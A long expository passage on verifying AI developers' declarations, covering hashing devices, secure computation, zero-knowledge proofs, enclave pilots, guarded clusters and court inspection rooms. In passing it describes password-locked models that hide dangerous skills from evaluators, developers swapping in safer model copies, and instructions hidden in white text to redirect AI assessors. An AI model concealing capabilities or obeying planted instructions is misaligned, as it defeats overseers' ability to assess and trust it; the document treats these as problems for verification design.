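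Cankaya and colleagues want to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. They propose a device that sits on a data centre's cables and hashes everything that passes in or out. An optical fibre carries the hashes to the verifier, and a passive splitter sends the developer a copy of the signal. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must send the matching data to a guarded facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hashes.

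If a share *p* of the records is false, then *k* random picks include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, a verifier who checks 3,200 random picks has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

The same formula shows roughly how much an employee's memory could help the verifier. Suppose a device like this had hashed the training data as it entered the cluster during the engineer's eleven-week run, and one record in 100,000 contained pathogen sequences. With 3,200 random picks from the whole run, the verifier would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one of those records. If the engineer reports that the sequences all went in during week eight, and the verifier draws its 3,200 picks from that week, the chance rises to about 30 per cent. If she remembers the day, it rises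 to about 91 per cent. These figures assume that data arrived at a steady rate.

The device is still a concept, and Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for clusters that serve customers. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. In their worst case, the developer would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data a year from a cluster of 100,000 chips. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

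### Comparing an answer without showing it

When the engineer states a fact from memory instead of reading the declared one, the comparison should reveal only whether the two match.

The commitment alone cannot keep the comparison private. If the developer gave the employee the random number *r*, she could compute the hash for the percentage of code she remembers being declared, perhaps 12 per cent, and check whether it equals *c*. But she could also try all 101 whole-number percentages until she found the one that matched. A private comparison needs a procedure in which every guess requires the developer's participation, so that both sides can count the guesses.

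Cryptographers call the general method *secure two-party computation*. Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Suppose each has between one and ten million. The first millionaire sets out ten locked boxes, numbered 1 to 10. She has seven million, so she puts a note with "yes" into boxes 1 to 7 and a note with "no" into the other three. The second has four million, so he opens box 4 while she looks away, and they destroy all the boxes before she can inspect them. He found "yes", so he knows that she has at least as much as he does, and he tells her this. But he can't tell whether she has four million or ten, and she doesn't know which box he opened.

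On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes. Cryptographers have since extended the approach to any calculation that two computers can perform on their owners' secrets. The developer's computer would prepare 101 boxes for the engineer, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. If the declared share is 4 per cent, box 4 contains "match" and all the others contain "no match", so she finds "no match" when she opens box 12.

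In basic versions of these procedures, which assume that both sides follow the steps, a dishonest developer could put "match" into every box. Stronger but slower versions require each side to prove that it followed the steps, and can also require the developer to use the number it sealed in its commitment. Without this last requirement, the developer could enter any number, and a match would be no evidence about the declaration.

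The two sides must also decide who receives the result. The developer shouldn't, because it could punish the engineer for a mismatch. If the engineer receives it, she can choose whether to report a mismatch, but she could also use her questions to probe other people's projects. If only the verifier receives it, the engineer learns nothing new, but a slip of memory might look like an accusation before she can reconsider. The developer's computer takes part in every comparison, so the developer knows when one occurs. All visitors would therefore have to enter the same number of facts.

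Researchers have developed the theory of secure computation for decades, but there seems to be no published trial in which employees used it to check an AI developer's declaration. A secure enclave could run the same check faster if both sides trusted the hardware.

### How much a yes or no gives away

Even if one yes-or-no answer reveals little, a series of them can reveal a secret exactly. Suppose the declaration contains a secret whole number between one and a million, such as the number of examples in a specially prepared set of training data. A visitor who may ask whether the number is larger than any chosen value can start with 500,000, then keep asking about the middle of the range that remains. Each answer halves that range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty answers are enough to find the number.

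How easily visitors could guess the number depends on the kind of question they may ask. If they may only ask whether it equals a certain value, twenty attempts have a 20 in a million chance of finding it. But people remember round figures, so a useful comparison has to allow some tolerance, which makes guessing much easier. If anything within 5 per cent counts as a match, about 140 well-chosen guesses cover the whole range from one to a million. A verifier that received the results and told visitors what to enter could try all these guesses in one round of visits by a large team.

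The two sides would therefore have to limit the questions. They could agree on a list before anyone arrives and cap the total number of comparisons for each figure across all visitors, since a cap per visitor would not prevent a coordinated search. Even then, a figure with few possible values is hard to protect, because 101 visitors could together try every whole percentage from 0 to 100.

For such figures, it may be better to ask only about the rule. The engineer would state whether code made up more than 5 per cent of the training data, and the computer would check whether the declaration gives the same answer. Hundreds of visitors could answer this question without revealing more than one of them would, because they would all be testing the same fact. However, a developer could then misstate the share without detection, as long as the declared and true figures were on the same side of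 the limit.

### Training transcripts

Researchers have also looked for ways to check the record against the model, not just against an employee's memory. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that AI chips occasionally log a hash of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a training transcript, which holds the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. It would later have to produce a transcript that accounts for the logged hashes. The verifier could then repeat the training between a few pairs of saved copies and check whether it gets nearly the same weights.

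Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tests of whether a transcript lists the real training data. One test relies on the tendency of models to predict text unusually well soon after training on it. If the transcript places a batch of data just before a saved copy of the model, that copy should predict the batch especially well. This test would probably expose invented data more easily than a small omission, such as the missing pathogen sequences.

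These transcripts are proofs only in a loose sense, because they make a false account hard to construct but don't rule it out. Scher thinks the data tests need further research before anyone could use them in practice. Baker and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to detect data and code that a developer has designed to fool a verifier who repeats only part of the work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

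A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For instance, the developer could commit to a model's weights and prove that this model gets a certain score on a test. If the score were false, the developer would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for language models. An auditor first decides how to calculate the score and what range is acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer can't tune the model to the test or switch to a safer model. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and returns the score with a proof. The score might measure how well the model predicts specialist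 texts or how likely it is to refuse harmful requests. It must come from a formula fixed in advance, so a test in which experts judge long answers about pathogens would probably be harder to include.

Whether this is practical depends on how quickly a developer can prove what a large model computed. *DiFR*, a late 2025 paper on checking models' outputs with less computation, described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for commercial use. Several groups have since published measurements. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) covers GPT-2, a small and old language model, on ordinary processors. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving the outputs of much larger models on a single graphics processor, and also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic.

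| Source | Model | What the proof covered | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, citing earlier work | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One token of output | 2,646 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 in three sizes | A context of 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | The main operations only | 131 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
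| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Texts of 1,024 tokens, 24 at a time | About 111 tokens a second |

These times come from different hardware and cover different things, so they don't form a single trend. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations rather than timing a complete proof. Solberg gives a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but the proof isn't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so the system as built suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, according to Solberg, but by default each proof checks only one output token.

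Solberg's proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, this version chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3 per cent of the time. If a test score is close to a danger threshold, the two versions' scores could fall on different sides of it.

Some researchers reduce the computing needed by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few entries of a hash tree. However, this method relies on an assumption that its designers tested by experiment, while other systems rely on cryptographic assumptions. Its proofs also include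 some of the weights, which a developer with a secret model would want to keep private.

### Proofs of the training itself

A test result is a claim about a finished model, but the engineer's complaint about the pathogen sequences concerns how the developer trained the model, which is much harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and requires far more computation than running a model. Each training step also builds on the one before.

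Early practical systems handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A later system, Kaizen, could handle VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen took about 15 minutes per training iteration, so 100,000 iterations would take nearly three years.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is more manageable because a developer can leave most of the weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports total proving times of 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proofs to records of where the training data came from, which is closer to what the engineer's case requires. Each training step takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights change. At the faster rate, 10,000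 steps would take about 47 hours, and a laptop could check the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds.

Proving a full training run still looks impractical. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If a proof of training had the same overhead, proving the engineer's eleven-week run would occupy its 4,000 chips for roughly another nine to ten years. That estimate is optimistic, because training also involves calculating how to change the weights. For now, a verifier could ask for proofs of test results and perhaps of fine-tuning, but would need other evidence about the main training run.

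### Sealed falsehoods

A commitment fixes a false statement as firmly as a true one. If the developer writes that the training data contained no pathogen sequences and commits to that sentence, later checks will confirm only that the sentence hasn't changed. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) see a similar weakness in model cards, the descriptions developers write of their own models. They propose that a neutral party run the training platform and hash the data, settings and finished model as training proceeds. Their prototype accepts only a few ready-made types of training for simple tasks, because developers who could run their own code might falsify the record. A frontier developer could hardly work under that restriction, so it would probably still write at least part of the record itself.

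Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. The developer in the example could commit to the copy of the model it saved before week eight, let the verifier choose the test, and correctly prove that this copy scores below the danger threshold. The engineer would know that the finished model is different. If customers use the finished model, the verifier could demand proof that their answers come from the committed weights, and would discover the switch. But if only the developer's own staff use it, the verifier might never learn that a later copy exists unless one of them mentions it.

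## Secure enclaves and jointly guarded clusters: designs and pilots

A secure enclave can run an entire declared model at close to its normal speed, whereas the overseen computer is too small and zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow. With an enclave, the verifier could repeat the biological-weapons test from the engineer's example instead of accepting the score in the declaration. However, both sides have to trust a chip. Several organisations have built such systems and run AI models in them, so the evidence goes beyond designs and proofs. But the pilots served outside evaluators, and the systems would need some additions before an employee could use them to check her employer's declaration.

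### How an enclave keeps secrets

When someone uses another person's computer, the owner might read the data, or might run a different program from the one requested and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave reduces both risks.

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them to sign its attestation reports. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and this key disappears when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and inspected the memory should find only scrambled data.

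According to Trask and colleagues, the computer's owner and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat these protections. Such collusion is probably a small risk for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company. The argument is less reassuring for AI declarations, because the developer may own the computer, and under a treaty the state behind the developer may have influence over the chip maker.

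### A session from start to finish

If the verifier wants to repeat the declared test, both the developer's weights and the verifier's secret questions have to go into the enclave, and only the score should come out.

The session begins with *measurement*, which here means hashing the software. A computer loads its software in layers, from the firmware that starts the machine to the program that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes go into the attestation report, where an altered operating system would show up as a different hash.

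The hashes are only reassuring if the software is harmless. If an enclave accepted remote logins, for instance, an administrator could sign in after the attestation and change the program. The enclave's operating system therefore must have no screen, keyboard or remote logins, and its programs must be able to send out only what the two sides have agreed on.

*Reproducible builds* connect the hashes to software that people can read. Software converts the source code that programmers write into the file that the computer runs. Converting the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because each file records when it was created. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who converts the published source gets the same file and the same hash. Without this, the verifier would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.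 The verifier can also leave the rebuilding to somebody it trusts. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution by publishing it.

Each side then checks the attestation for itself. It sends the enclave a fresh random number that has to appear in the report, so that the machine's operator can't present a report from before a change. It confirms the chip maker's signature and compares every hash with the one it expects. The lowest layers are an exception, because chip makers don't publish the source code of the software built into their processors. Both sides have to trust that software, but it is the same for every customer, so the machine's operator can't substitute a special version to target one of them.

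Next, the two sides load the weights and the questions. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and they use it to encrypt this data so that only this enclave can read it. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe uses PySyft, a program from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, which holds back each side's code until both have approved it. One side has to start the enclave and pay for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.

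Finally, the enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to one or both sides, as agreed beforehand. The developer may worry that the secret questions will reveal more than a score. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to pass or fail and having the program block any test that tries to read individual weights. The verifier could also show the developer more of the test, but that would make it easier for the developer to prepare the model to pass.

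The approval step assumes that each side can read the other's code, but a developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues point out that secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which aren't secret. They propose letting the developer black out the sensitive passages while a tool checks that these use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden passages can't copy out the questions, without learning how the model works.

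All this establishes what ran, but not whether it was the right thing to run. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes this point about a similar design for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. For each application, the enclave would sign a dated record containing the assessment and hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules. A record like this would help in the engineer's case by identifying which saved copy of the model was tested.

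### From five rows of data to a commercial model

In 2024, OpenMined ran a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They evaluated GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset that the institute hosted. Anyone can download GPT-2, so a leak of the model would have harmed nobody. Trask and colleagues write that the trial showed which security features were still missing, but did not protect the real secrets of two organisations.

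Their own test in 2026 did involve real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of the AILuminate safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then judged. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's main memory.

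In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

Trask and colleagues believe this was the first use of enclaves to keep one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark secret from each other. They don't report the model's scores or the number of prompts. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an evaluation of this kind can be completed, but little evidence of how well the system would work for a large one.

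Outside evaluators want to keep their tests secret because models do better on tests they have already seen. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. A verifier with a secret test for dangerous capabilities would have the same worry, and more reason to worry if the developer wanted to cheat.

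Computing speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but the figure comes from a 2023 post by Apsey and colleagues on the technical blog of Nvidia, which makes the chip. The slow parts were legal agreements and code review, as in the 2024 trial. A programme for employees might get more use out of this work than a single evaluation does, because hundreds of visitors could use the same approved code.

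Enclaves are also coming into use for related work. MLCommons has used the same Google service to evaluate encrypted models for medical imaging. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and lets outsiders check which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. Bicakci also discusses research on "attestable audits", which run a safety benchmark inside an enclave so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested and on which benchmark.

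### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the 2026 pilot. First, Gemini's software contained proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and the tool for blacked-out passages could not cover all of it either. AVERI knew and accepted this.

Second, nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. A private signing key goes into each build, so an outsider using the same source gets a different file. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

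The third gap is that Google, which had made the model and owned the machines, also ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves concerns machines owned by a third party that holds neither secret, but here the owner was the company from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. None of this suggests that anything went wrong, and AVERI's trust was probably reasonable, since Google had volunteered and had little to gain from stealing the prompts. A developer that had filed a false declaration would have a much stronger motive to interfere.

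Trask and colleagues also don't describe comparing the weights with an earlier commitment. That comparison mattered less in the pilot, but a verifier checking a declaration would have to require it to stop the developer from loading a safer model for the check.

The pilot's hardware would also be too small for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 of these chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as their next step.

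### How far to trust the chip

Researchers with physical access to machines have broken the guarantees of enclaves, and a developer that keeps the machine in its own building has the same access. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the hardware as well as checking its attestation.

Baker and colleagues are wary of current chips in general. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and attestation technology. Academic security experts told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after they have sold the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

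That sum is less alarming for checking declarations, because it applies to schemes in which every chip in a developer's data centres helps to verify its own work. A verifier that only repeats tests might need a few dozen or a few hundred chips, and could afford to replace them if someone found a serious flaw.

Tamper evidence may also be a better standard than perfect security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. Ansari argues that hardware should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, and compares this with the IAEA's approach to nuclear sites. A company might well decide not to tamper with a server if it expects inspectors to find the broken seal. Harack and colleagues add that most such measures put none of the developer's secrets at risk.

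Tamper evidence works better for detecting cheating than for protecting secrets. If an inspector finds a broken seal, the verifier can throw out the test result and run the test again. But if the developer has read an engineer's answers from the machine, finding the broken seal can't make them secret again.

### Clusters that both sides guard

If one side doesn't trust the chip maker, both sides can instead physically guard a group of servers, called a *trusted cluster*. A lot of secret data can enter the cluster, but only small results can leave.

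In the design by Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it can be confident that the tests run correctly. The developer would control what leaves by managing, in effect, an outer room around the equipment. Its guards there could block cables and radio signals, search people on their way out and make sure that the operators' screens show only what they should. Somebody could bribe a guard, but developers already face that risk in their own data centres.

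The verifier would buy its chips from suppliers it trusts, but the developer's model might run on chips from other suppliers. The verifier could use the same type of chip as the developer, but a hidden flaw in that chip might make the test result wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. Software could also imitate the developer's chips, but one expert told the researchers that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real ones.

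Harack and colleagues describe a version for rival states. The cluster would stand in a country not closely aligned with either, and nothing would normally go in or out without the consent of both. Couriers could bring the developer's encrypted files and deliver the key separately. The cluster would check the files against commitments that the developer's own data centre had produced earlier, run the tests and delete everything. Since an attacker might seize the building, each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device that could hold data. The states could use several sites, so that no host country could demand favours by threatening to close the only one.

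This design would still use enclaves inside the guarded building. The guards would make the chips harder to tamper with, and the enclaves would reduce what a corrupt operator could see.

The trusted cluster is still only a proposal. Baker and colleagues list building one as an open challenge. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They also write that nobody believes today's civilian AI data centres could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. A small building used only for tests should be easier to defend than a commercial data centre, and it may not need an internet connection. But it would also be an exceptionally valuable target, because it might hold the weights of several countries' best models at different times.

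### What an employee could add

The pilots showed how a particular model responds to particular prompts. An employee may know whether it is the right model.

Suppose the developer declares that its finished model scored 20 per cent on the biological-weapons test, where the danger threshold is 25 per cent. An enclave repeats the test on the declared weights. Separately, before seeing the declared score, the engineer tells the verifier what score she remembers.

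| Score when the enclave repeats the test | Score the engineer remembers | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | The declaration is correct, or the developer misled the engineer too |
| 31 per cent | 31 per cent | The developer declared a false score |
| 31 per cent | 20 per cent | The developer changed the model after she saw the result, or the test differs from the original |
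| 20 per cent | 31 per cent | The developer loaded a different copy of the model, or she remembers another test |

The employee's contribution is clearest in the last row, where the repeated test agrees with the declaration and every hash matches. Without the engineer, the verifier would close the case.

The engineer may have no biological-weapons score to remember, because perhaps nobody ran that test on the finished model. But if the team gave every saved copy the same harmless test, such as one in mathematics, she may recall that the scores rose from about 55 per cent in week seven to about 70 per cent at the end. The enclave could run that test on the declared weights. A score of 55 per cent would suggest that the developer had declared an earlier copy, and the verifier could ask for the final one.

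Baker and colleagues describe a technical way to get the same answer, in which the chips that train a model sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced it. Programmers have already published a limited version. Such certificates would make the verifier less dependent on anyone's memory, but they require trustworthy security features in the developer's training chips, not just in a few test machines.

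### Hiding who prompted a test

The developer must not find out that the engineer suggested the mathematics test. The secrecy in the 2026 pilot would help, although its designers intended it for another purpose. If the developer can't read the prompts, it can't tell that the verifier has started asking about mathematics, or work out who might have suggested it.

An enclave also requires less of the developer than the two-party computation described earlier, in which the developer's computer takes part in every comparison. The developer can approve the code and load the weights once, and after that the verifier could run tests for a whole team of visitors without the developer's involvement. The cap on repeated questions would still have to apply, but the enclave's program could enforce it.

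A developer that hosts the enclave can see when the chip is busy, and might learn something from the timing. It could also switch the machine off in the middle of a session. To make the timing less revealing, the verifier could collect suggestions from everyone who visits in a given month and run them together, adding enough routine tests to make every month's session equally long.

If the verifier hosts the enclave instead, the risk shifts to the developer, which would have to leave its weights, its most valuable secret, in a machine the verifier can physically access. It may be best to use separate machines for comparing employees' answers with the declarations and for checks that need the weights. A small machine in the verifier's office could compare the score an employee remembers with the declared one, since that doesn't require the weights. The weights could stay on a machine in a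 building the developer guards, or in a trusted cluster, and that machine would never hold an employee's name or answers.

### Scores that don't repeat exactly

A different score on the second attempt isn't proof of a lie. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model has a 20 per cent chance of getting each one right. The standard error of its score is

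√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

and about 19 runs out of 20 will score between 14.5 and 25.5 per cent. An engineer who remembers 24 per cent hasn't contradicted a repeat that gives 19. If she remembers 31 per cent, chance is a poor explanation, because fewer than one run in a thousand would score that high. With 2,000 questions, the usual range shrinks to about 1.8 points on either side of 20.

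The developer can remove most of this variation by keeping better records. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why a model might give different outputs for the same input, and think fairly simple methods can handle all six. To reproduce deliberate randomness, the developer records the starting number of its random number generator and the verifier reuses it. In some models, requests processed together can also affect each other's outputs, so the verifier has to rerun the whole group.

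Rounding is harder to handle. Chips round off the results of their calculations, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. The simplest solution is to calculate with whole numbers only, which give the same total in any order. But Solberg's measurements showed that the whole-number version of a model can behave a little differently from the ordinary one, so the developer would need to use that version for the original test as well. Hardware faults are so rare that repeating a suspicious calculation should be enough to rule them out.

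A rule could require developers to keep these records for every declared test. The verifier could then expect an exact match, and even a small difference would need an explanation. The engineer's memory would still be approximate, so her evidence would count mainly when the gap was large.

### Fixed programs, people and AI agents

Baker and colleagues compare three possibilities for who or what decides which tests to run, and Harack and colleagues discuss the first two at greater length.

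A fixed program is the easiest for a developer to accept, because the developer's experts can read it beforehand and see what it will send out. However, the people who write it have to foresee every problem. A program written in January to run the biological-weapons test wouldn't run the mathematics test that an engineer mentions in July. The two sides could allow for later tests by approving a program that accepts any set of questions and returns only a score.

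Harack and colleagues suggest calling in human assessors when automated tests find something wrong or the verifier disputes a result. The assessors would see only what the developer had agreed to show them, and would report a single yes or no for each judgement. They could signal it with something as simple as a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. In an extreme case, assessors might live and work in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues admit this would be unworkable in most situations. Assessors are also little help with the largest files, because a person can make sense of a short plan for running a model but not of a petabyte of training data.

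AI agents could adapt their tests as they go, and the operator could erase their memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Agents have improved quickly at long software tasks since then, so manipulation may now be the bigger concern. Bicakci warns that grant applicants could hide instructions to an AI assessor in their documents, for example in white text on a white page. A developer could do the same in its training data or code. Bicakci proposes first converting every document to plain visible text and recording anything suspicious, but accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

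Agents seem especially promising when paired with employees. An engineer could say that the pathogen sequences were added in week eight, and an agent inside the enclave could search that week's data for them and answer yes or no. She wouldn't have to remember file names, and nobody would have to read the data. Of the three options, this one probably makes the best use of a vague but truthful memory, provided the developer loaded the real data into the enclave.

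The developer has to trust tests it can't read. Secret questions presented as a search for dangers might instead probe for trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Experts from neutral countries could inspect the tests, or several organisations could write tests for the same danger and compare the results. The two sides could also replace some of the secret questions with public ones at random. If the test then turned out to do something very different from its stated purpose, the developer would have grounds to object.

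Some dangers are hard to test in an enclave. Harack and colleagues note that their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, since data could enter or leave through them. This would exclude many tests of what an AI agent can do in the real world.

A model can also have hidden abilities. Evaluations show only the least that a model can do, because a better tester might get more out of it. Harack and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model to reveal a dangerous skill only when the prompt contains a password. The enclave would run this model correctly and report a low score, and it isn't clear that even skilled testers with full access would discover the password lock. An engineer who had helped to build the lock could tell the verifier about it.

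## What supervised inspection in courts and arms control shows

Lawyers already read other companies' secrets on guarded computers, and weapons inspectors interview people who work for foreign governments. These practices are useful evidence because they involve real secrets and opponents with strong reasons to obstruct each other, whereas Google volunteered for the 2026 enclave pilot. But nobody designed them for an employee who wants to contradict her employer without the employer finding out.

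### Source-code rooms

When one technology company accuses another of infringing its patent, the accuser's experts may need to read the other company's source code. The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. Its optional section on source code describes something close to the overseen computer.

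The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The computer isn't connected to the internet or to other computers. The opponent's lawyers and experts can search and read the code there during business hours, but they can't copy any of it onto a device. The owner may watch them, but only to check that they aren't recording, copying or transmitting the code.

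Some code leaves the room on paper. The visitors may request printouts of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or testimony, but not in order to read the code for the first time. The owner numbers the pages. The visitors must keep them locked away and may not scan them. If a witness looks at a page during questioning, the owner collects it at the end of the day.

Nobody can take back what an expert remembers, so the order also controls who may see the code. The owner receives each expert's CV and a list of everyone who has paid the expert in the past five years, and has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the opponent's need. Another optional clause bars people who have seen the code from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. The career ban that Harack and colleagues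 consider for human assessors would work similarly.

The model order bars past and current employees of either party from serving as experts, so the engineer who remembers a missing training run couldn't inspect her employer's code for the other side. But a separate clause lets the other side show secret material to the person who wrote it, or to anyone else who already knew the information. The proposed employee session relies on the same reasoning.

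The model order has no specific rule about notes, so parties have argued over them. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 decision in which the same court approved Apple's terms. The visitors had to review the code and take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. They had to leave their phones outside, but Apple promised them a landline. An engineer checking her employer's declaration would have good reason to refuse such terms, since the employer could search the computer afterwards for her notes.

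The federal court in Delaware reduces this risk through its *Default Standard for Access to Source Code*. The owner supplies a password-protected computer, which an independent escrow agent then keeps. If the two sides can't agree on an agent, each proposes candidates and the court chooses. Both sides pay the agent. Two outside lawyers and two experts may use the computer, and nobody from the owner's side can access it again while the parties are gathering evidence.

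This would suit employees much better than a room at the developer's office. The escrow agent could keep the computer between visits and destroy it at the end, but both sides' experts would still need to examine it before the first visit.

### Inspecting an AI developer's training data

Similar rooms have appeared in copyright suits against AI developers. The plaintiffs want to know whether a developer trained its models on their books or articles, and the evidence is in training data that the developer keeps secret. In autumn 2024, a California magistrate judge adopted a protocol for authors suing OpenAI to inspect its training data. It provides for a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view this data.

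A few days later, a New York judge approved an agreement between OpenAI and several newspapers, including the *New York Times*. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), the inspectors use a secured laptop at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure location OpenAI chooses. The laptop connects to a larger computer that holds the training data. OpenAI provides a directory and search tools, and the inspectors can ask it to install other tools. They can also leave automated searches running for days if they give notice.

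The inspectors write notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a storage device at the end of the day, while OpenAI supervises. The notes may identify particular files and include statistics, such as how often a search term appears, but they may not contain the training data itself. Inspectors also can't encode or encrypt their notes, presumably because that could hide copied data.

To take an excerpt away, the inspectors save it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then has seven business days to provide a copy or object. If the two sides can't agree, the inspectors can go to court. This procedure works for litigants, who will have to show their evidence to the other side anyway, but it wouldn't work for an engineer, because the developer would see from her choice of excerpt what she had noticed.

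OpenAI may watch the inspectors only from outside the room. It must also provide a nearby unmonitored room with internet access, which corresponds to the interview room in the employee session.

OpenAI learns every inspector's name at least five business days before the person's first visit. Inspectors show photo identification and sign a log of when they enter and leave. These rules make it easier to trace a leak, but they would expose an employee who visited alone.

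| Arrangement | Where the computer is | How the owner of the secrets may supervise | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California, source code | Usually the office of the owner's lawyers | It may watch the visitors, but only to prevent copying | Limited paper copies |
| District of Delaware, source code | With an independent escrow agent | It has no further access to the computer | Copies, generally only if the owner agrees |
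| Southern District of New York, OpenAI's training data | OpenAI's offices or a secure location it chooses | It may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying | Notes without training data, and excerpts after review |
| Proposed employee session | Not yet specified | It has a representative in the room, who can't see the screen | A hash |

Other developers have since accepted similar terms. The Southern District of New York's 2025 order of the same title gives the plaintiffs nearly identical access to data that Microsoft used for post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Three authors suing Anthropic agreed on a protocol with the company in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The protocol also covers source code and provides that the company's lawyers should not review the inspectors' electronic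 notes.

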